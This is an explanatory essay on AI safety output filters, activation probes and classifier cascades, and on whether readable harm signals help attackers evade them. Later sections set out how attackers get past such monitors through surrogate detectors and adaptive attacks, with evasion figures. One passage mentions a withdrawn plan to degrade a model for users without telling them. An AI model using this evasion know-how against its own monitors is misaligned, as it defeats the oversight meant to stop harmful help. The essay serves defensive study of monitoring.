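# Do safety filters that make harm detectable help attackers?

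## What output filters do and what attackers know about them

An output filter checks whether a language model's response is harmful and, if so, blocks or flags it. Companies that host large models run such filters because training a model to refuse harmful requests has not been enough. Users keep finding jailbreaks, inputs that make a model give help its safeguards should prevent. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) gives this reason for the separate monitoring Google has added to its models.

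A filter gives a response, or the model's internal state while writing it, a score that is higher for harmful content, and the provider acts on that score. The same signal might also help attackers, who use or modify the system to get harmful help. Whether it does depends a good deal on details such as which part of an exchange the filter reads and whether the user learns the result.

### One request, from prompt to verdict

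Suppose a user asks Claude, Anthropic's model, why mixing bleach with ammonia is dangerous. The model splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through its layers. At each layer, it computes a long vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. It uses these activations to pick the first token of the answer, appends that token to the text, and repeats the process. By the time a sentence appears on the screen, a filter could check the prompt, the response so far, or the activations computed for both.

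*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 and that uses all of them. It starts with an activation probe, a small classifier that reads harmfulness from the model's activations. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and keeps a running average across tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. The system passes the exchange to a second filter, the exchange classifier, only if the average exceeds a threshold. The exchange classifier judges the response together with its prompt. It is a separate language model, which Anthropic fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and it reads only text. The system bases its verdict on 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the exchange classifier's score.

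Anthropic ran this system on live traffic through December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores real exchanges but blocks none of them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic for a second look, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, or about 50 requests in 100,000. The bleach question might well be escalated, but it ought not to be refused.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier design with separate filters for the prompt and the response. The response filter was a language model with an added scoring component. After each token, it estimated how likely the finished response was to be harmful, and the system stopped the stream once the estimate crossed a threshold. A response can look harmless to a filter that hasn't seen the prompt, so Cunningham and colleagues used one classifier that reads both. The probes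 that Kramár and colleagues built read activations from the prompt alone, so they can classify a request before any response exists. Operators who don't build their own filter can download a guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which is a separate language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe.

### What the user notices

Other software has to act on an output filter's score to stop a response that exceeds the threshold. When Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to attack their system, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged a response.

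According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when a filter blocks a response on Anthropic's API, the response breaks off and comes with the stop reason "refusal", a policy category such as "cyber" and a sentence of explanation. A refusal written by the model itself arrives as ordinary text, so a user can tell whether the model declined or a filter stopped it.

Silent flagging gives the user the full response and leaves a record that only the provider sees. Most real arrangements fall between this and visible blocking. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly hits high thresholds gets an error and a warning email. If it continues, usually past seven days, it loses access. By this description, a single risky request may produce no visible reaction. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company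 also returns errors on individual requests from customers whose data it does not retain, presumably because it has no stored data to review later. ChatGPT users may see only a slower answer and a notice. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* cautions that these do not by themselves mean the user broke a rule.

A provider can also substitute a weaker response. When Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filters fire, it hands the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's system card. Anthropic also planned to make Fable 5 less effective for developing frontier AI models, without telling the user. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It withdrew the plan within 48 hours, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* in the newsletter thezvi.

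An attacker who sees a block learns that the attempt failed and can try again, whereas a silent flag gives no feedback. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) train a secret mark into the activations behind harmful responses. They assume silent flagging throughout, so the attacker's chance of evading the detector does not improve from one query to the next. The drawback is that the user receives the harmful response, although the provider can later review it, close the account and repair the defence. Silent flagging is therefore a poor choice when a single answer does the damage, but it may be a good one when misuse takes weeks of exchanges. Aremu and colleagues concede that hidden detection risks opaque surveillance.

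### Two error rates and one threshold

A filter can fail in two ways. The evasion rate is the share of harmful responses that it fails to flag. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. Take an invented test with 200 harmful responses and 1,000 harmless exchanges, in which the filter gives each a score between 0 and 1:

| Flag if the score exceeds | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed |
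|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 120 | 80 | 10 | 990 |
| 0.5 | 180 | 20 | 100 | 900 |

With the threshold at 0.9 the evasion rate is 80/200, or 40%, and the false-positive rate 10/1,000, or 1%. With the threshold at 0.5 both are 10%. The two rows describe the same filter. In symbols, if $s$ is the score and $\tau$ the threshold,

$$\varepsilon(\tau)=\Pr[s\le\tau\mid\text{harmful}],\qquad \mathrm{FPR}(\tau)=\Pr[s>\tau\mid\text{harmless}].$$

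Raising the threshold $\tau$ never lowers the evasion rate $\varepsilon$ or raises the false-positive rate. Anyone can therefore reduce a filter's evasion rate by lowering $\tau$. If one filter misses 10% of harmful responses and another misses 40%, the comparison doesn't show which filter is better unless both have the same false-positive rate.

The usual remedy is to fix the rate of wrongly blocked harmless requests first. Before running any attack, Aremu and colleagues set each threshold so that only 1% of a separate batch of harmless examples score above it. Cunningham and colleagues allow a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a study of a single guard, compares filtering policies at the same limit on wrongly refused requests. Filters can also be compared when they catch similar shares of harmful requests.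 *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested two guard models as filters on medical prompts, and each blocked over 98% of the harmful ones. One also blocked 64 harmless clinical questions, 6.4% of the total, while the other blocked only 1.3%, which makes it the better filter for that job.

Kramár and colleagues instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. In their results, catching more attacks could mean flagging far more ordinary traffic. A simple linear probe missed 99.1% of harmful prompts with very long contexts and wrongly flagged 0.5% of ordinary long prompts. A variant that combines the scores of individual tokens differently missed only 1.7% of the harmful prompts but flagged 13.6% of the ordinary ones. Another probe missed none of the long attacks but flagged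 44% of the ordinary long prompts.

False alarms carry so much weight because almost all users are harmless. In a million harmless exchanges, a 1% false-positive rate means 10,000 wrongful flags, and a 0.05% rate means 500. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries in a shadow deployment, but the technical paper counts all refused queries, including those rightly refused, so 0.05% is in effect an upper limit on the false-positive rate. That is at most a twentieth of the 1% that Aremu and colleagues allow. A filter that misses 40% of harmful responses at a 1% false-positive rate will miss at least as many at 0.05%.

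The evasion rates of two studies are not comparable if the studies measured false positives on different sets of harmless examples, even if both report a false positive rate of 1%. When Kramár and colleagues used the model Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier, it flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts and 14.1% of legitimate questions about computer security.

Some papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one. This is a reasonable summary, but it can mislead. Two of the monitors that Aremu and colleagues tested had the same AUROC, 0.93, on one family of attacks, but at a 1% false-positive rate one missed 61% of harmful responses and the other missed 46%.

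### What the attacker has

An evasion rate also depends on what is assumed about the attacker. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recommends that developers state what a safeguard must achieve, against which threat actors and under what assumptions, before weighing the evidence. For filters, the most important assumption is what access the attacker has.

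An attacker knows at least the design of the filter. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in their paper that a linear probe screens all traffic and how much its score counts, but not the probe's learned weights. Sharma and colleagues say that they left out certain details of their own system to protect it. Aremu and colleagues rely less on secrecy. Following Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, they assume an attacker who knows the whole method except the key, a secret random value needed to read the mark.

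The next form of access is querying the guarded model, which any customer can do. If the filter flags outputs silently, the attacker learns only how the model behaves. When it blocks them visibly, each query also reveals the filter's yes-or-no verdict, which gives the attacker crude access to the filter too. But every query goes through the provider, which can close an account that repeatedly triggers the filter.

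Querying the filter directly is more useful to an attacker, who can submit any text and get back a label or a score with no model in between. OpenAI's Moderation API, a hosted classifier, is free to use, according to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*. A downloaded guard model is better still, since the attacker can use computing time to test against it offline, where the provider sees none of the tests. If the provider runs the same guard model, the attacker has an exact copy of the filter. Otherwise the attacker has a surrogate detector, an approximation of the deployed filter that helps only as far as it resembles the original. An adaptive attack is one built with knowledge of the defence it must defeat. Aremu and colleagues use the term more strictly, for attacks built using the output of some detector of the same family.

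Someone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can run the model on their own machine and choose whether to use an external filter. A classifier or probe on the provider's servers doesn't monitor that copy. Its only built-in safeguards are those trained into the weights, which the holder can change through further training.

These kinds of access are hard to rank, because an attacker can have more access to the filter than to the model, or the reverse. They may own a complete copy of the filter but have only rented access to the model. Or the provider may host its own modified version of an openly released model such as Qwen, which leaves the attacker with a near-copy of the model but no access to the deployed detector. Aremu and colleagues design for this second case.

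### What "detection" can mean

Most papers use "detection" to mean that the provider's filter scores a harmful exchange above its threshold. Evasion and false-positive rates measure only this kind of detection.

An attacker may also detect that a filter exists. This takes no skill on Anthropic's interface, because Anthropic documents the filter and labels each block with a category. Silent flagging is harder to confirm in any given exchange, though attackers can learn that a provider uses it if the provider publishes its methods.

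Locating a filter means finding out what its score depends on, which for a linear probe is the direction it measures in the model's activations. Locating what the filter guards means finding the harmful knowledge inside the model, or the requests that bring it out. An attacker can know that a probe exists without knowing its direction, and can get under a threshold by trial and error without locating either the filter or what it guards.

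These distinctions turn the worry about readable signals into a comparison of probabilities. For a fixed level of attacker access and a fixed false-positive rate, let $h$ be the probability that an attack draws a harmful response from the defended model, and $\varepsilon$ the probability that the filter then misses it. The attacker succeeds with probability $h\varepsilon$. In the undefended baseline, which is the same test on the same model without the safeguard, nothing flags the response and the attacker succeeds with probability $h_0$. Since $\varepsilon$ cannot exceed 1, the safeguard helps the attacker only if $h$ is larger than $h_0$. The signal would have to make harmful responses easier to obtain before filtering, perhaps by pointing to the material it guards.

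A weaker claim is that attackers who can read the signal evade the filter more often than attackers who cannot. Suppose that $h$ and $h_0$ are both 30%, and that learning to read the signal raises the evasion rate from 40% to 80%. The attacker's success rate then rises from 12% to 24%, which is still below the 30% for the model with no filter. The phrase "the filter helps attackers" could mean either claim, and evidence for the weaker one does not establish the stronger. Does a readable signal help an attacker compared with the same model and no filter, or only compared with the same filter and a signal that the attacker cannot read?

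## Filters that read harm from text and activations

A filter that only reads text or activations does not change the model. Given the same prompt, the model computes the same response with or without the filter, which can only cut that response short. For any fixed attack, $h$ therefore equals $h_0$, and the filter's entire effect is on the evasion rate $\varepsilon$. Anthropic has built two generations of such filters, and the papers on them are detailed enough to show what determines $\varepsilon$ and what trade-offs come with lowering it.

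### Written rules and synthetic examples

The first generation starts from a list of rules in ordinary English that set out what the filter should block and what it should allow. Sharma and colleagues call this list a constitution. The chemical-weapons version classes acquiring restricted chemicals as harmful, and explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications as harmless. The list of harmless uses was essential for keeping unnecessary refusals down.

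Anthropic turns the rules into training data with a "helpful-only" model, which was not trained to refuse. This model writes requests for every category on both lists and then answers them. Another language model removes any refusals. To vary the examples, the developers translate and paraphrase them, combine some with known jailbreaks, and have a model generate new attacks. Contractors supply harmless conversations. If a new threat appears, the developers can edit the rules and run the process again.

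They train two filters on the result, an input classifier for the prompt and an output classifier for the response. The output classifier is awkward to train because each example has one label for the whole text, whereas the filter needs a score after every token. Sharma and colleagues therefore compare the estimate at every token with that one label. For a response of $T$ tokens the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

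$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{BCE}(y,p_t).$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, and $p_t$ is the estimate after $t$ tokens. BCE stands for binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and it keeps the training from overfitting. During training, $p_t$ gradually changes from the score at token $t$ to the highest score up to that token. The highest score better matches real use, where a stream stays cut off once its score crosses the threshold, but training on it from the start can be unstable.

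The prototype that outside attackers tested refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real product. Sharma and colleagues then made smaller classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and expanded the harmless list. They also reset the thresholds by trying many pairs and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives.

This improved system guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against chemical-weapons requests. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it refused 0.38 percentage points more than the model did alone, and it added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer users. The increase amounts to only 19 extra refusals, so the second decimal means little. It also applies to only one constitution, the rulebook the system follows. With a constitution covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same method had a false-positive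 rate of about 1.74%.

### Why the response needs its prompt

Sharma and colleagues knew that some responses look harmless without their prompts, so they trained the input classifier to block prompts that ask for such responses. But that classifier had to recognise the request before the model had written anything, while the output classifier checked the response without seeing the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found attacks that got past both.

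The exchange classifier first scores the prompt alone. It then scores the response in batches as the model writes it, always together with the prompt. This needed no special training, because the existing input classifier worked well on whole exchanges. The system stores its computations on the earlier text, so it doesn't reprocess the conversation for each new batch.

In human red-teaming, the exchange classifier roughly halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities per attempt. It also cost 50% more to run than the first generation because a model the size of Haiku, instead of a smaller one, now had to read every response.

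### The probe and its smoothing

The guarded model already computes activations for every token, and a probe can read them for almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues join the activations from all layers at token $t$ into one long list of numbers, $\psi_t$. The probe computes

$$z_t=W^{\top}\psi_t+b,\qquad p_t=\sigma(z_t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}},$$

where $W$ holds one learned weight for each activation and $b$ is a learned constant. The score $z_t$, called a logit, can be any number, and $\sigma$ converts it into a probability of harm. A logit of 0 means 50%.

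Cunningham and colleagues illustrate how little compute a probe needs with Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, for which they count 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe that reads all of these activations needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

Scores for single tokens are noisy, so the training averages them over the last 16:

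$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}z_{t-k}.$$

An invented example shows why, using a window of four tokens instead of 16 for brevity. The filter flags an exchange when the average exceeds 1. One text is a safety warning that contains an alarming word, and the other is a set of harmful instructions.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, score | −3 | −3 | −2 | 5 | −2 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
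| Warning, average | | | | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −2.75 |
| Instructions, score | −3 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Instructions, average | | | | −0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The warning contains the highest score in the table, but its average never rises above −0.5. No token in the instructions scores above 3, but the scores stay high enough that their average passes 1 at the sixth token. Without averaging, any threshold low enough to flag the instructions would also flag the warning. In a 16-token window where the other tokens score −3, a single token would need to score above 61 to trigger a flag.

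The average takes several tokens to catch up when a response turns harmful, and a very long window would dilute a short harmful passage. Cunningham and colleagues got the best results with windows of around 16 tokens, and much shorter or longer windows did worse. In deployment they use an exponential moving average, which mixes each new score into a running value, because the system only has to store one number between tokens.

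### Training on the tokens that matter

The probe's training labels, like those of the first generation, cover whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges in the training data share the same harmless opening, and only one goes on to become harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the opening, although nothing in it is harmful. The softmax-weighted loss avoids this by giving more weight to positions with higher scores:

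$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t=16}^{T}w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\kappa}}{\sum_{t'=16}^{T}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\kappa}}.$$

The constant $\kappa$ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1. For the harmful instructions in the table, the five averages get weights of about 2%, 7%, 25%, 33% and 33%. The later tokens get most of the weight, so the probe incurs almost no penalty for scoring the opening as harmless.

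In a harmless exchange, the same weighting penalizes confident mistakes. If the average is 3 at one position and −2 at four others, the mistaken 3 gets 97% of the weight. This suits a filter that stops the response at the first flag, because one false alarm would cut off a good answer.

Cunningham and colleagues tested these choices on about 7,000 recorded red-team exchanges, with every filter set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Removing the averaging or the weighting made the probe worse, and removing both made it worse still. Reading fewer layers also made it worse. The full probe almost matched the exchange classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason not to let it refuse anything by itself.

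### What the cascade saves

In a cascade, the first filter escalates exchanges to a second filter instead of refusing them. Many more false alarms are acceptable than if it refused exchanges itself, so it can be cheap to run. In Anthropic's first cascade, the first filter was a language model that cost about a third as much to run as the second filter and escalated about 10% of traffic.

If running the more compute-intensive classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the first stage takes roughly 0.33 units and the second roughly 0.1. Screening therefore accounts for over three-quarters of the 0.43 total. A probe that uses almost no compute for screening and escalates 5.5% of traffic reduces the total to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the previous amount. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction.

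They compare four systems, starting with their own implementation of the first generation:

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The roughly 40-fold reduction in compute that they report, from 150 to 3.5, is measured against the most compute-intensive system. Compared with the first generation, the reduction is about 29-fold. Cascades account for only part of it, since the updated second-stage classifier alone would have cut compute to a third. Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at about 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

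The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic's announcement compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 system's 0.38% and calls it an 87% drop. But the 2025 figure came from 5,000 conversations, under different rules and thresholds. The drop from the first-generation system in the table is only about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The rates come from different periods, so the smaller differences may only reflect changes in traffic. The case for the final design rests on its lower compute use and better red-team results.

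### Why two kinds of filter help

For an escalated exchange, the system combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

A strong score from one filter can outweigh a mild score from the other. For example, if the probe gives 4, the sum is negative only if the classifier gives less than about −4.9.

Combining filters is useful only if they miss different responses. Take a simpler system that refuses whenever either of two filters fires, and suppose that each filter misses 10% of harmful responses. If the misses are independent, both filters miss the same response 1% of the time. If they always miss the same ones, the second filter adds nothing and the system still misses 10%. For a correlation $\rho$ between the misses,

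$$\Pr[\text{both miss}]=\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2+\rho\sqrt{\varepsilon_1(1-\varepsilon_1)\,\varepsilon_2(1-\varepsilon_2)}.$$

This gives 3.7% for a correlation of 0.3 and 8.2% for a correlation of 0.8. A weighted sum also depends on the correlation, though the details differ.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly their filters ranked recorded attacks by suspiciousness. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier agreed less than two language-model classifiers did. Adding the probe to the Haiku-based classifier also improved detection much more than adding the second language-model classifier. They chose the mixing weights on the same data they used to test the combination, which inflates the measured improvement, but equal weights did almost as well.

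The probe and the classifiers were trained on the same kind of examples, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. A classifier processes the text with its own, smaller network, whereas the probe uses activations that the guarded model produced while processing the prompt and working out an answer. A disguise that misleads a classifier may therefore fail against the probe, because the guarded model must still recover enough of the meaning to give a useful answer. However, the probe only adds up activations with fixed weights, and this sum can miss context that a language model can detect.

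Anthropic goes further in its announcement, claiming that internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's output. The ranking experiment doesn't establish this, because it used static recordings and so nobody could adapt an attack to the probe.

An attacker doesn't always have to defeat both filters, either. The classifier reads only what the probe escalates, so a harmful response that stays below the escalation threshold gets through whatever the classifier would have made of it. Let $\tau_1$ be the threshold for escalation and $\tau_2$ the one for refusal. Among harmful responses, the evasion rate is

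$$\varepsilon=\Pr[z_{\text{probe}}\le\tau_1]+\Pr[z_{\text{probe}}>\tau_1\ \text{and}\ z_{\text{final}}\le\tau_2].$$

Setting $\tau_1$ low reduces the first term, which no improvement to the classifier can do. Anthropic's probe escalates about 110 exchanges for every one that the system refuses, so to avoid escalation, a harmful response has to score lower than the most suspicious 5.5% of ordinary traffic. It has to stay that low throughout, because the probe keeps scoring as the response grows. An attacker who can't avoid escalation has to lower the combined score, either by misleading both filters or by misleading one of them very badly.

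### Google's probes for very long prompts

Google's probes for Gemini read prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which a harmful request may take up only a few lines. This explains the failures Kramár and colleagues found in simple probes. One linear probe missed 99.1% of harmful long prompts because it averaged its token scores over the whole text. If 100 harmful tokens score 4 and the other 900,000 score −3, the harmful tokens raise the average by less than 0.001.

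The variant that flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts had the opposite fault. It scored each prompt by the highest value of a moving average in which the newest token counts for half, and a brief spike is likely somewhere in nearly a million tokens.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages over windows of ten tokens, giving more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as informative, and uses the highest average as its score. A run of suspicious tokens therefore counts wherever it occurs, and a single odd token counts for less. The probe missed 3.0% of the harmful long prompts and flagged 1.2% of the ordinary ones. A more conventional probe did about as well after training on long prompts, but this made its training 22 times as expensive.

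Their cascade also differs from Anthropic's, because the probe can pass a prompt with a low score or flag one with a high score by itself. Only prompts with scores in between go to a language model. When the probe deferred about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap widely, so the saving is much more certain than the reduction in error. Sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse, which suggests that the probe was right in some cases where Flash was wrong.

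Google has used these findings to deploy probes in production that detect when a model is being misused for cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues caution that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Reading many tokens also makes an activation probe less vulnerable to ordinary typing errors. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that a typo changes the activations sharply at the misspelt word, but that the effect fades quickly further on. When the text contained several kinds of error, a probe that read a single position detected 12 percentage points fewer harmful examples at a 1% false-positive rate, and adjusting the threshold could not fully recover the loss. Probes that combined many positions lost at most half a point when the errors were in one place, but about 3.8 points when they were spread through the text.

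### Newer filters at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's earlier filters also used a cascade. Cunningham and colleagues describe a fast classifier that first checked the topic, such as whether a conversation concerned biology, and a slower one that then judged the harm. In *Path to Astra* (2026), its account of preparing to release the model Astra, OpenAI reports that, starting with GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read activations to detect cyber abuse.

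Anthropic has extended its two-stage design from weapons to cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the developers collected examples of harmful cyber exchanges, added variations that resemble the jailbreaks they worry about most, and gave extra weight to long tasks that a model carries out in many steps. On ExploitBench, a test of whether models can exploit known flaws in a browser component, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so a model could do a good deal of work first. The benchmark doesn't measure how well the filters handle users who try to hide what they are doing.

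The same cybersecurity request can come from an attacker or from someone testing their own network, and the text may not show which. Anthropic sorts such requests into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign uses. Fable 5's filters are meant to stop the first two, but they also block a large fraction of the low-risk requests and some benign ones as a "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting more false positives so that fewer dangerous requests get through.

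The filters on Fable 5 activate in less than 5% of cases, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. That upper limit is 100 times the 0.05% refusal rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the newer filters cover more subjects. A false alarm also disrupts the user less, since the older model still answers.

Anthropic has since changed what its safeguards block. According to the Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic kept the Fable 5 safeguards for that model but allowed users to search for vulnerabilities in source code. It made the same exception for Fable 5.1. Blocking the same response could therefore count as correct in June and as a false positive in September.

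Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, use the guarded model itself to check for misuse. After each response, the system adds a short instruction that has Claude output whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to write a few more tokens.

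On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so harmful conversations that both miss don't lower the score. A 1% false-positive rate would be high for a filter that refuses requests, but it is more acceptable in one that ranks conversations for review. Since June, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. Its weakness may be that a prompt that gets a harmful answer out of Claude could also distort Claude's assessment of that answer. This risk is probably smaller with a separate classifier.

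## The argument that a readable signal helps evasion

To flag harmful responses, a filter has to measure something that separates them from harmless ones, and an attacker who knows what that is also knows what to avoid. The argument that a readable signal helps evasion has four premises:

1. The attacker learns what the filter measures.
2. The attacker obtains the filter, a copy of it or its verdicts.
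3. Whatever defeats the copy also defeats the original.
4. The response that gets through is still useful.

If all four premises hold, the attacker can search for a working attack in private and send the provider only the finished version. A designer can prevent this by making any one premise false. Attackers can also evade a filter without such a search. In tests by Aremu and colleagues, Llama Guard missed 90% of the harmful responses to an automated attack that took no account of any filter. The argument concerns only the additional evasion that a readable signal makes possible.

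### Knowing what the filter measures

Keeping attackers from learning what a filter measures is hard. Aremu and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI describe their filters openly. Even a provider that published nothing would have to tell customers what it forbids, and an attacker could then collect examples of forbidden and permitted text and train a classifier on them. The premise that attackers can learn what a filter measures would be false only if the design were secret, and only until someone leaked or guessed it.

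Cryptographers have long avoided relying on secret designs. In an 1883 essay on military cryptography, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Many people have to know how a cipher works, and replacing it after a leak is slow, while a key is short and easy to change.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a published filter must have a low evasion rate even against an attacker who knows the architecture, the rules behind the training data and the threshold. Whatever stays secret must be replaceable and unpredictable, like a random key, which an attacker can't guess from knowing the method. A downloadable guard model fails this test because nothing about it is secret. A private probe is a less obvious case. Its weights are secret, but they come from training on examples of harm, so someone who trains on similar examples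 may get similar weights. For the same reason, retraining the probe after a leak would help little.

Under the principle, a company can keep its design secret, which can slow attackers down, but the design's security must not depend on that secrecy.

### Attacking a copy

If a provider runs an unmodified public guard model, attackers have an exact copy, and whatever defeats it also defeats the original.

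A provider can prevent this by keeping its filter's weights private and offering no way to score text directly. The attacker then sees only yes-or-no verdicts on their own exchanges, each of which carries at most one bit of information. If a filter blocks 199 of 200 attempts, the average is about 0.045 bits per attempt, because the attacker could nearly always have predicted the block. A copy of the filter, by contrast, can return a score that shows whether each change to an attack helped.

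An attacker without the filter can still build a surrogate detector and hope that attacks on it carry over. Aremu and colleagues tested this by giving their automated attack an extra goal, evading a surrogate. At a 1% false-positive rate, the deployed filters missed the following shares of harmful responses:

| Deployed filter | Surrogate | Evasion, attack ignores filters | Evasion, attack uses surrogate |
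|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Smaller Qwen3Guard | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | Smaller Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% |
| Activation probe | Separately trained probe | 75% | 93% |

The surrogate helped only against the probe. Against the two guard models, the attack did slightly worse than when it ignored filters, though it still evaded them most of the time. Aremu and colleagues explain that a surrogate helps only to the extent that it predicts the deployed filter's decisions, and that retraining a probe always yields much the same direction in the activations.

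This is a problem for probes on openly released models. It matters less for a model like Claude, because an attacker who can't run the model can't train a probe on its activations. A provider that hosts an open model can use a secret key, which an attacker can't recover by retraining. When the probe read a mark made with a secret key, the surrogate attack's evasion rate was 37%, compared with 68% for the attack that ignored filters.

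### Whether the evading response is still useful

An attack that gets past a filter still fails if it no longer draws out a harmful response. Suppose an attack gets a harmful response 30% of the time, and the filter misses 10% of those responses. The attacker changes the attack until the filter misses 90%, but the changes also cut the rate of harmful responses to 12%. The attacker's success rate rises from 3% to 10.8%, still well below the 30% it would be without a filter.

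The trade-off should be harsher if the filter measures something that the model also uses to produce its answer. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, describe a filter of this kind, called LADE. Before a model starts to answer, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming first. A harmful request makes "Sorry" more likely, but it also shifts the probabilities of many tokens that the model will probably not choose. Lee and colleagues averaged these probabilities over 253 harmful requests and 249 harmless ones. For each token $v$, they computed the difference

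$$\Delta(v)=|\mu_h(v)-\mu_b(v)|,$$

where $\mu_h$ is the average for harmful requests and $\mu_b$ the average for harmless ones. They kept the 500 tokens with the largest differences.

For a new request $q$, LADE reads the probabilities of those 500 tokens and rescales them to sum to 1. This gives a list of numbers, $x(q)$, which LADE compares with the lists for known harmful requests. It finds the five closest and averages their distances:

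$$d(q)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\lVert x(q)-x_j\rVert.$$

If the average distance is at or below a threshold, LADE refuses the request. It classifies the request before the model writes anything, so it isn't strictly an output filter. The signal seems to come largely from safety training. LADE classified requests with 68% accuracy on the base version of Google's Gemma-7B and 94% on the version trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones.

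To evade LADE, an attacker has to change the model's first-token probabilities and still get a harmful answer from the same model. Lee and colleagues argue that a separate guard model is easier to evade because getting past the guard and getting a harmful answer from the model are more separate problems.

They tested this with an attacker who knew every component of the filter, including its threshold. The attack had the same computing budget against each filter, and the guarded model was Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last column of the table covers 50 harmful prompts:

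| Filter | Caught, ordinary attack | Caught, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| LADE | 100% | 24 of 50 |
| WildGuard | 99.7% | 11 of 50 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 1 of 50 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91.7% | 0 of 50 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 61.3% | 0 of 50 |

LADE did best but still lost more than half of its detections. With so few prompts, sampling error alone puts its true detection rate between about 35% and 61%. LADE also wrongly flagged 6.8% of a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, compared with 0.8% for WildGuard. On general-knowledge questions, LADE flagged none and WildGuard flagged 4%.

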